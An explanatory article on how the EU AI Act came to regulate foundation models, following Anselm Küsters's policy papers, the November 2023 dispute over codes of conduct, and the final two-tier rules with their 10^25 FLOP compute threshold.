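# Anselm Küsters on foundation model rules in the 2023 AI Act negotiations

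## Küsters and the AI Act before November 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The proposal did not address companies that build large models with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT. Before adopting the law, the EU institutions argued over what it should require of these companies, and the dispute reached a crisis point in November 2023. Anselm Küsters, the digital policy expert at the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, commented on the dispute. Two papers from the previous winter show his initial position.

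Küsters has run cep's division for digitalisation and new technologies since 2022, according to his Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin profile, *Dr. Anselm Küsters*. He trained as a historian and also holds degrees in economics and European law. For his doctorate, he used computer analysis of texts to trace ordoliberal ideas through EU competition decisions, according to his profile of the same title at the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Theory. Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought which holds that the state should set and enforce the rules of the market and otherwise keep out of it. His research on the school does not prove that he belongs to it, but both of his early papers on AI use its vocabulary.

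### Models without a fixed purpose

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament later put much the same definition into its version of the Act, as PYMNTS reported in *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that older machine learning required a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task, and that the result could still be unreliable. For example, a model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. The developer of a foundation model trains it once, at enormous scale, and the same model can then be used for conversation, computer code, images and many other tasks. Negotiators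 also used the term "general-purpose AI", which is the only one of the two terms in the final Act.

The Commission had based its proposal on how AI is used. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, gives examples. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It listed others as high-risk, including exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and the evaluation of evidence by police, and set requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Limited-risk uses were subject only to some transparency requirements, and uses such as spam filters and video games had no obligations. The Commission suggested voluntary codes of conduct for everything below high risk.

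Gstrein and colleagues point out that a language model has, by definition, no specific purpose on which to base a risk category. Someone who sells exam-scoring software knows what it is for and can test it on exams, but the developer of a language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to invent beer recipes or to sift job applications. Lawmakers could wait until somebody put the model to a risky use and then regulate that person, who had not built the model and could not see inside it. Or they could regulate the developer, who would have to prepare for uses that nobody had thought of yet.

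### From the first draft to Article 28b

The law firm Taylor Wessing describes how the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, changed its approach to general-purpose AI under three successive presidencies. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone put it to a use that the Act covered. France, the next chair, added certain duties for general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk AI or as part of it. The Czech presidency then proposed the full set of high-risk duties for these systems.

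Ministers adopted a more cautious text on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU (2022) announced in *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI only after an implementing act specified how. That act would follow a consultation and an impact assessment. The Council also narrowed the high-risk class to exclude systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks.

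Parliament went straight to the developer. On 14 June 2023 its members approved their amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its summary of the vote. Among the amendments was a new Article 28b, whose wording the European Parliament (2024) published in the EU's Official Journal. Under it the provider of any foundation model, open-source ones included, had to do the following:

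- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts involved;
- apply standards for saving energy and resources, once those existed;
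- write technical documentation for the companies that build on the model, and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative AI also had to tell people they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Parliament and Council could now enter the trilogue. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) quotes a common definition of trilogues as "informal tripartite meetings on legislative proposals" between representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission. The EU treaties do not mention them. The meetings take place behind closed doors, and Parliament and Council must afterwards approve an identical text. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament dropped the idea of imposing the same duties on every foundation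 model at the session of 24 October 2023. The negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of which came from companies outside Europe.

### December 2022: prediction in a crisis

In *AI as Systemic Risk in a Polycrisis*, published a week after the ministers' vote, Küsters (2022) called the Council's text "a step in the wrong direction". ChatGPT had been released barely two weeks earlier, and he mentions neither it nor general-purpose models. He writes about predictive AI tools that score borrowers, flag suspicious payments or direct police patrols.

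Such tools learn from past observations, mostly from fairly quiet years. Severe crises are rare (Küsters cites an average of one financial crisis every 25 years), so developers have few cases to train on, and the data on those tend to be patchy. When a shock changes how people behave, the software keeps applying the old pattern. Küsters takes the word "polycrisis" from the economic historian Adam Tooze. It means several shocks that interact and do more harm together than they would separately.

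Küsters's main example is the card fraud software that the American company Fair Isaac Corp (FICO) supplies to large banks. When the Covid pandemic began, the software was still based on people doing much more of their shopping in person. As customers in lockdown moved online, it flagged many of their purchases as problematic and recommended refusing millions of legitimate payments, just as people were trying to order essentials. He gives a similar example from China, where Ant Group's automated credit scores had kept default rates as low as one per cent. The scores drew partly on users' hobbies and shopping preferences, which changed abruptly when people isolated themselves. He concedes that financial stress explains some of Ant's trouble.

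Küsters worries about predictive policing for another reason. Fewer patrols in a district lead to fewer recorded charges, so the software then recommends still fewer patrols, even if the district contains a busy station or an important energy supplier. He uses "systemic risk" to mean failures of this sort spreading through society as banks and authorities rely on fast, opaque tools. In the final Act, the phrase is instead a legal category for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

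He concludes from this that a purely risk-based law may not be enough, because "we cannot know the overall risk of a given system". A risk class reflects a judgement made at one moment, and circumstances change afterwards.

Küsters nonetheless accepts the risk classes and wants more systems to count as high-risk whenever the economic or political climate suggests that their training data no longer reflect reality. During a war, a pandemic or a loss of critical infrastructure, limited-risk systems would also have to meet the high-risk requirements. Küsters calls such systems "crisis-sensitive" in cep's notice of the paper. He would keep the Council's new exemption, which he thought good for start-ups, but only for systems whose output would be immaterial to a decision even under several simultaneous shocks. He also wants dominant companies and public authorities to face the strictest transparency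 duties.

Küsters describes the problem more convincingly than he solves it. He does not say which authority would declare a crisis or when the extra duties would end, and a company cannot quickly produce better training data when a war starts. It is also doubtful that the high-risk label would have helped the cardholders. If FICO had carefully tested a fraud model in 2019, the model would presumably have passed on that year's data. Regular checks after launch might have caught the problem, and Küsters makes a stronger case for these. He cites a 2021 McKinsey survey of 1,843 firms, which suggested that most did not regularly monitor their AI programs after launch, and he calls for a legal duty to publish AI audits.

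### January 2023: five pillars for ChatGPT

Küsters turned to language models in *ChatGPT erfordert mehr digitale Mündigkeit* (Küsters 2023), a paper of 27 January 2023 that cep published only in German and announced in English as *Chat GPT requires more digital maturity*. "Digital maturity" (*digitale Mündigkeit*) means informed use by people who understand roughly how the technology works. Küsters puts this ahead of regulation and proposes information campaigns and teaching in schools and universities. A language model produces one plausible word after another and has no separate check on whether the result is true. Küsters went through a public database of 150 reported errors, most of them from ChatGPT, and found wrong facts and faulty logic, arithmetic and physics. He rejects a ban, as well as detailed regulation that could slow innovation in a fast-changing field. He argues that policymakers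 should limit themselves to five "pillars".

Küsters put model transparency first, arguing that developers should disclose which texts they trained on and what logic their algorithms follow. Outsiders could at best use the leading models through a programming interface. Without the full weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's output), it was hard for them to study a model's biases or adapt it to European uses. Küsters expected the AI Act to help, citing Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's negotiators, who had said that developers would have to be more open about how they build and train their models.

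Küsters fears that OpenAI's interface could become a bottleneck for competition. If whole industries come to depend on it, the company could gain the kind of power that the big technology groups already hold elsewhere, and the EU would again be legislating years too late. He does not expect a single winner in the very long run, because rivals train similar architectures on similar data. But if a model did become an essential input for other industries, he would consider regulating its provider as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on powerful platforms.

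Fair access depends partly on price and partly on geopolitics. OpenAI was reportedly about to charge 42 dollars a month for a better service, and Küsters cites an estimate by the German AI association that 73 per cent of large language models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. He suggests publicly funding a large European model, trained on data that reflect values the EU cares about. He admits that this may look radical, and his case depends on language models proving as revolutionary as people were predicting. BLOOM, an open model from an international research community, might be a cheaper alternative.

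The fourth pillar, standards that protect users' control, contains the firmest duties. Küsters would require developers to build in limits against hate speech, monitor outputs for disinformation and lock out abusive users. He also envisions European standards for training that cover data protection, transparent algorithms and carbon neutrality. Users who publish text from a chatbot, for instance in a scientific article, should document that fact and the prompts.

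Küsters mostly asks questions about intellectual property and personal data. Developers scrape their training data from the internet without the consent of living artists, and he leaves open whether every author should have to agree or be paid. On confidentiality, he mentions that Amazon had warned its staff not to share secrets with ChatGPT.

In the paper's summary, Küsters advises that the AI Act confine itself to "framework conditions", because nobody can be sure which way innovation will go. He still welcomes the plan to bring general-purpose AI into the Act, given how complex, opaque and risky these systems are. Leaving them out, he warns, would shift legal responsibility from the developers to the users of AI systems, which would heavily burden small European companies and start-ups. He also has reservations about the Council's version. He reports the view of legal scholars that no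 one could run a risk management system for every possible use of such a model, and he expects no concrete rules soon, since the Commission would have a year and a half after the Act's entry into force to adapt them.

Parliament's Article 28b, five months later, partly overlaps with the pillars, covering openness about training data, safeguards against harmful content and attention to energy use. It goes beyond them by adding quality management, registration and independent experts. It does not cover competition or public funding, two of Küsters's larger concerns.

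### How far the two papers agree

Küsters's positions in December and January differ less than they first appear to, although he wanted more systems in the high-risk class in December and warned against detailed rules in January. He already used the phrase "framework conditions" in December, when he asked for rules simple enough to let start-ups emerge and to let the market sort sensible tools from useless ones without damage to society in the meantime. The January paper also contains real obligations. The two positions concern different kinds of systems, since a bank's fraud detector has a known purpose, while nobody has yet decided what a language model will be used for.

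Duties that tighten whenever a crisis strikes are in some tension with stable rules that a company can plan around, and Küsters did not return to the idea of such duties in January. His December doubt about risk classes is also a good argument for separate rules on foundation models. If nobody can know the overall risk of a fraud detector, the overall risk of a model with thousands of uses is even harder to know. This argument is perhaps better than any he gave in January, but he did not make it in either paper.

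The papers show that Küsters wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI and to place some of the legal responsibility on its developers. He also consistently wanted to spare start-ups and ask more of dominant firms. That would fit a tiered approach, though he had not proposed one for models. It is unclear from the papers whether he would prefer binding rules or the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023. The word "oblige" in the fourth pillar points towards binding rules, but he wrote it ten months before the three governments made their proposal, and he does not mention fines. He also does not suggest identifying the most capable models by training compute, the measure negotiators agreed on in December 2023.

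## November 2023: codes of conduct or binding rules

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to find rules on foundation models that both Parliament and the member states could accept. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October to the member states' ambassadors, sets out Spain's plan for the trilogue of 24 October. Every developer of a foundation model would have to document the model and its training and evaluate it by standard methods. Companies building on the model would receive information about it and a chance to test it. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and let approved outsiders try to elicit unwanted behaviour from the model (red-teaming).

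The presidency suggested identifying the very capable models by a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer whose model was above the threshold could argue that it did not belong in this category, and a new AI Office could add models that were below the threshold. Further duties would apply to general-purpose systems with very many users, provisionally set at 10,000 businesses or 45 million end users.

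The October plan already included a code of conduct. The presidency admitted that knowledge of the risks from very capable models was "still evolving", so it wanted their developers to agree on good practice in a voluntary code. The code was meant to help them meet a legal duty to reduce risks, which would apply even without the code.

Some companies disliked the tiers from the start. Google warned in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that the thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field, and asked negotiators to reject the tier for widely used systems.

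According to Kohn and van Neerven's *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), the negotiators seemed close to agreement after 24 October, and the presidency turned the plan into a draft on 5 November. The main dispute was over who should define the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to do so within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself. On 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

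The talks broke down three days later, at a technical meeting on 10 November. Several large member states, including France and Germany, asked the presidency to withdraw the whole approach, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that Parliament's representatives walked out because the presidency no longer had a clear mandate. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, as saying the following week that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a ten per cent chance.

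### The non-paper

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Their non-paper (an informal position paper), *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and rejected a two-tier approach. The three governments were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on the models.

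Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document explaining how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The card could include the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, examples the governments took from industry practice. The card was the only mandatory element of the code. The rest could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process on AI and the article on voluntary codes in the Commission's original draft.

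An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, the EU could set up a sanctions system after analysing the failures and carrying out an impact assessment.

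The governments did not say how long the observation period would last. A sanction system would presumably have needed new legislation, and the AI Act had already taken two and a half years. Only breaches of transparency could lead to sanctions, although the codes were also supposed to protect models against abuse. A developer could therefore have published an accurate model card for a badly protected model without risking a fine.

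The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate uses rather than the technology. They also opposed writing "un-tested norms" into law. These two reasons for their proposal do not fit together very well. If the risk lies entirely in the applications, binding rules for models are a mistake however well tested they are, and it is odd to ask developers for red-teaming results at all. If the only problem is that the norms are untested, it makes sense to try them out first and make them binding later. The proposed observation period fits this second argument much better.

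### The case for codes of conduct

The worry about untested norms was well founded. The presidency had conceded in October that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure the capabilities of the most advanced models. It had taken its compute threshold from very recent research on language models alone. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected that a model's size does not determine its risk. In a separate statement supporting the three governments, Bitkom argued that models were advancing so fast that fixed rules would soon be out of date, while the parties to a code could keep adapting it. It added that developers cannot foresee all the uses of their models and so cannot assess the risks effectively.

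The governments also had domestic companies to protect. Kohn and van Neerven report that the French start-up Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared strict rules would put them at a serious disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. OpenAI, Meta and Google were far ahead in computing power, funding, data and talent. The Europeans had started to catch up, and Aleph Alpha had recently secured a 500 million dollar funding commitment. If compliance costs about the same for every developer, it hurts smaller developers most.

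It is less clear why this should count against tiers. The strictest duties would mainly have applied to the leading models, most of which were not European, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have avoided them unless they caught up. Perhaps they expected to catch up. If not, the worry must have been about the basic duties for everyone. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 small companies and start-ups, did object to those. In a statement of 30 November, it warned of prohibitive costs and the disclosure of trade secrets, and it considered existing law sufficient for copyright.

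The association agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on applications, and it called a classification by FLOP impractical and inflexible. But many of its members build on other companies' models, sometimes for high-risk purposes. Without good documentation from the developers, these members take on a liability risk they cannot manage. European developers could lose them as customers to their richest competitors, who can promise to cover any legal claims and would become even more powerful. So although the association supported the non-paper, it wanted a clear list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined set of developers, which is close to a binding lower tier.

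### The case for binding rules

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, opposed self-regulation from the beginning. At a press briefing on 7 December, recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023), he pointed out that a company can leave a voluntary code when it loses interest, and the authorities then have no further power over its models. He gave the example of Elon Musk's Twitter, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation earlier that year.

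The three governments had a partial answer to this, because publishing a model card would have been compulsory. But a company that refused to publish one would at first have faced only bad publicity, and it could have dropped the rest of the code at any time. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. They recalled that the EU had regulated social networks only after a decade in which the companies set their own terms. Table.Media reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed their government's position.

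Jascha Bareis went further in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), writing that the proposal had no external check or sanctioning mechanism. That is too harsh, since the governance body could have checked the cards and sanctions could have followed eventually. Bareis argued more convincingly that the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies that use their models. The German AI Association shared much of this fear, although it took the other side in the debate.

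Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke at the same briefing as Hacker, disputed the idea that the risk lies in applications. She compared a flawed foundation model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead, and said it would be strange to make every household install a filter while leaving the spring untreated. She also drew the opposite conclusion from Bitkom's point about unforeseeable uses, arguing that a technology with so many uses that its developer cannot estimate the risks is high-risk by definition.

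The comparison works well for faults that arise in training, such as a bias that every product built on the model inherits, but less well for harm that depends on the user. An employer can use a sound model to reject job applicants unfairly, and the developer cannot entirely prevent that. Wachter accepted this and wanted duties for both developers and those who use their models.

Hacker also doubted that binding rules would ruin European developers. He cited a new study by the Future Society, a think tank, which estimated that developing a top model (one trained with at least 10^24 FLOP) cost around 60 million euros. Complying with rules like Parliament's would add about one per cent, or some 600,000 euros. Hacker thought that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford this, especially as the industry already did things like red-teaming. The estimate does not cover the possible loss of trade secrets.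 The percentage would also be higher for a small developer with a cheaper model, which is a good reason to spare small developers the heavier duties, as a tiered approach does.

### Where Küsters stood

No statement by Küsters on the non-paper, in German or English, has been found from the months before the deal. His earlier papers share premises with both sides. He thought, as the three governments did, that the direction of innovation was uncertain and that detailed rules might slow it down. He also regarded general-purpose AI as risky in itself, as their opponents did, and he believed that leaving it out of the Act would shift legal responsibility to the smaller companies that use it.

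### Binding duties and a code of practice

The Commission presented a compromise on 19 November, a day after the non-paper. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the text replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and took up the idea of model cards. It also kept the tiers. Models that posed a systemic risk would face additional monitoring obligations, and the Commission would initially judge that risk by computing power. Codes of practice would guide developers on how to comply, and the text did not mention sanctions.

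Table.Media reported on 21 November that binding rules had no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council (a vote weighted partly by population) while Germany, France and Italy opposed them. Parliament, in turn, rejected the non-paper. A meeting on 27 November ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators were now open to a code of conduct, provided the Act also contained basic duties to supply technical information. They wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risks. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

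Yet a day later the presidency asked the ambassadors for permission to offer more than that. A second note with the same title as October's, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, contains the draft articles. All providers of general-purpose AI models would have to:

- evaluate the model and keep technical documentation up to date;
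- give the companies that build on it the information they need to comply with the Act;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content;
- mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them.

Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. A model would be presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

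The presidency called these "only very limited obligations", and they were lighter than those it had planned in October. It had dropped outside red-teaming and regular independent audits from providers' duties. Hacker considered the rules for ordinary models too weak. He expected the compute threshold to miss even GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and would have preferred a threshold of 10^24.

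The draft did, however, address his objection to voluntary codes. A provider could demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved. A provider that stayed outside the code, or left it, would have to show by other adequate means that it met the same duties. The three governments had wanted a code instead of binding rules, but the draft made it one way of complying with such rules. Their model card remained only in a footnote, as something the Act's preamble might mention.

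The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on Friday 1 December, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reports. The presidency then had five days until the next trilogue.

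## The December 2023 deal: two tiers and a compute threshold

The trilogue that began on 6 December 2023 ended in a deal on 8 December. According to the European Parliament's statement that night, every general-purpose AI model would have to meet transparency requirements, and a second tier of models with systemic risk would also face stricter rules on testing, risk and security. The final Act kept both tiers, and their duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

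### The duties in the final Act

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a page of its online edition of the Act, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves;
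- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including authors' right to opt out;
- publish a summary of the training content, following a template from the AI Office.

This tier requires less than the presidency's November draft did. Article 53 has no separate duty to evaluate the model, and the duty to mark synthetic content moved to the Act's transparency rules for AI systems. The tier also drops Parliament's original demand that every provider reduce foreseeable risks.

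Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Parliament's statement had also mentioned reports on energy efficiency, which Article 55 does not require.

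Two days after the deal, Hacker's *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) called the upper tier "fairly comprehensive and good" and the minimum standards for other models "extremely toothless". Hacker wanted cybersecurity, red-teaming and safeguards against illegal output for all models, because a weakness in a model passes into every product built on it. Under the lower tier, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a mid-sized model is entitled to learn about the model's limits, but Article 53 does not oblige the developer to fix them.

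Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information do not have to write the documentation for authorities and downstream companies. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, since published weights reveal little about that data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the exemption narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, but it may rule out uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

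Hacker went much further, recommending a ban on the open release of models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP, because users who download a model can easily remove its safety features. That is a real problem, and a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. But the Commission now uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough minimum for counting a model as general-purpose, so Hacker's ban would have ended the open release of nearly all such models.

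### What survived of the non-paper

The documentation required by Article 53 covers much of what France, Germany and Italy wanted in model cards, including the model's capabilities and limits. The three governments wanted developers to publish the cards, but this documentation goes only to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, so the binding law gives the public less of this information than the non-paper would have.

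The deal also kept the codes but changed their function. Under Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office encourages the drafting of codes of practice and may invite all providers to take part. Civil society, downstream companies and independent experts may contribute. The codes should contain specific commitments, and participants should report regularly on how they carry them out. Industry therefore has a say in the details, and the details can change without a new law, which was one of Bitkom's main arguments for codes.

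The final Act kept the November draft's rule that a company's duties remain the same if it stays outside the code, so the three governments lost on this point. The European Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The provider should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU. Hacker, who had opposed voluntary codes, called this power "an excellent development" because it combines the industry's expertise with legal force.

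He also expected the codes to become safe harbours for companies, which slightly overstates their legal effect. Following a code makes it easier to demonstrate compliance and may reduce a fine, but only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption that a provider complies. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The code of practice was meant to be temporary but is still the main tool.

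The Act also kept something like the non-paper's observation period. The Commission could not fine anyone for the first year after the duties took effect, and providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the Act set the date when fines would become possible from the start, while the governments had wanted an impact assessment before the EU could even create sanctions.

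### How a model enters the upper tier

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the presidency's November draft. The draft's other trigger, 10,000 registered business users in the EU, no longer puts a model in the upper tier by itself, but the Commission still takes it into account when considering whether to designate one.

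A developer allocates computing power before a large training run, so it can usually tell in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the compute before the run begins, with a margin of error of up to 30 per cent. The estimate covers the initial training, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of that data. It does not cover safety evaluations or failed experiments.

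According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example by presenting test results showing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, since reducing the risk is one of the duties of the upper tier. The provider must fulfil those duties while it waits for a decision. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

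The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

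### Calculating training compute

For many language models, the guidelines offer a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the factor of six.

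Küsters listed the figures for several models in his January 2023 paper on ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Google's PaLM took about eight times as much compute, which is still well below the threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which is above the threshold. The last row shows a small model that the Commission uses as an example without naming it.

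| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Commission's "Model C" | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3% |

Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than PaLM but needed fifteen times the compute, because Meta trained it on twenty times as much text. The Commission's small model was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would cross the compute threshold at only about 46 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of GPT-3's size.

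The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, a provider can multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

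### Was the threshold too high?

In December 2023, Hacker preferred a threshold of 10^24 FLOP to the deal's 10^25. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models were above 10^25. The lower threshold would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's Bard to the upper tier. By the rule of thumb, it would have added PaLM as well. Hacker argued that models of this size already posed risks to safety and cybersecurity that "cannot be left to self-regulation".

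Since then, training runs have grown, so more models are above the threshold without any change in the law, which is part of what he wanted. A threshold of 10^24 would now apply to a model with fewer than five billion parameters if its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. It is hard to believe that every such model is among the most advanced, as the Act's definition requires.

But Hacker's argument does not depend on which models are the most advanced. A model that can help someone write malware can still do so after better models appear. The Act measures capabilities against the current frontier, and the Commission's guidelines say that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level. So a model could leave the upper tier because its competitors had improved, without becoming any safer. A relative standard makes sense if the main concern is new and poorly understood capabilities, but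 much less if it is a specific danger such as help with biological weapons. For such dangers, Hacker's proposal to require some safety work from every provider seems better than a lower threshold.

### Does compute measure risk?

Google had a more basic objection in its October 2023 paper. It argued that two models with the same training compute, measured in FLOPs, would have very different levels of risk if only one had carefully checked data and continuous safety tests. More compute reliably brings more capability only if the architecture, training method and data stay the same, and in practice developers keep improving all three. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but admitted they were not yet well established.

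Google was right that compute is a poor measure of a model's safety, but the Act uses it mainly to decide which developers must carry out safety tests. It would be odd to excuse a developer from testing because it had been careful. Compute is also more practical than test results for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A provider can still challenge the presumption with test results, the evidence Google preferred.

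The objection is stronger for models below the threshold. Google mentioned "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Under the guidelines, the developer does not have to count the compute that went into the larger model. A distilled model can therefore have much of a leading model's ability and still be far below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission could designate it, but would first have to find out about it, and a provider below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and is looking for other criteria that small companies could check easily.

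### The guidelines and the debate on an update

The "proxy" remark concerns a second threshold, which the Commission introduced in the guidelines in July 2025. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

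The guidelines also help companies that adapt other developers' models, as many members of the German AI Association do. Such a company becomes a provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The Commission expects few companies to reach that level for now. Even then, under the basic tier, the company's duties cover only its changes.

The threshold for systemic risk has aged faster. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said that only "a handful of companies" were developing models above it, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update,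 but the Commission had not committed to one.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so by delegated act (a type of secondary legislation) when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament and Council revised other parts of the AI Act through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. But the consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

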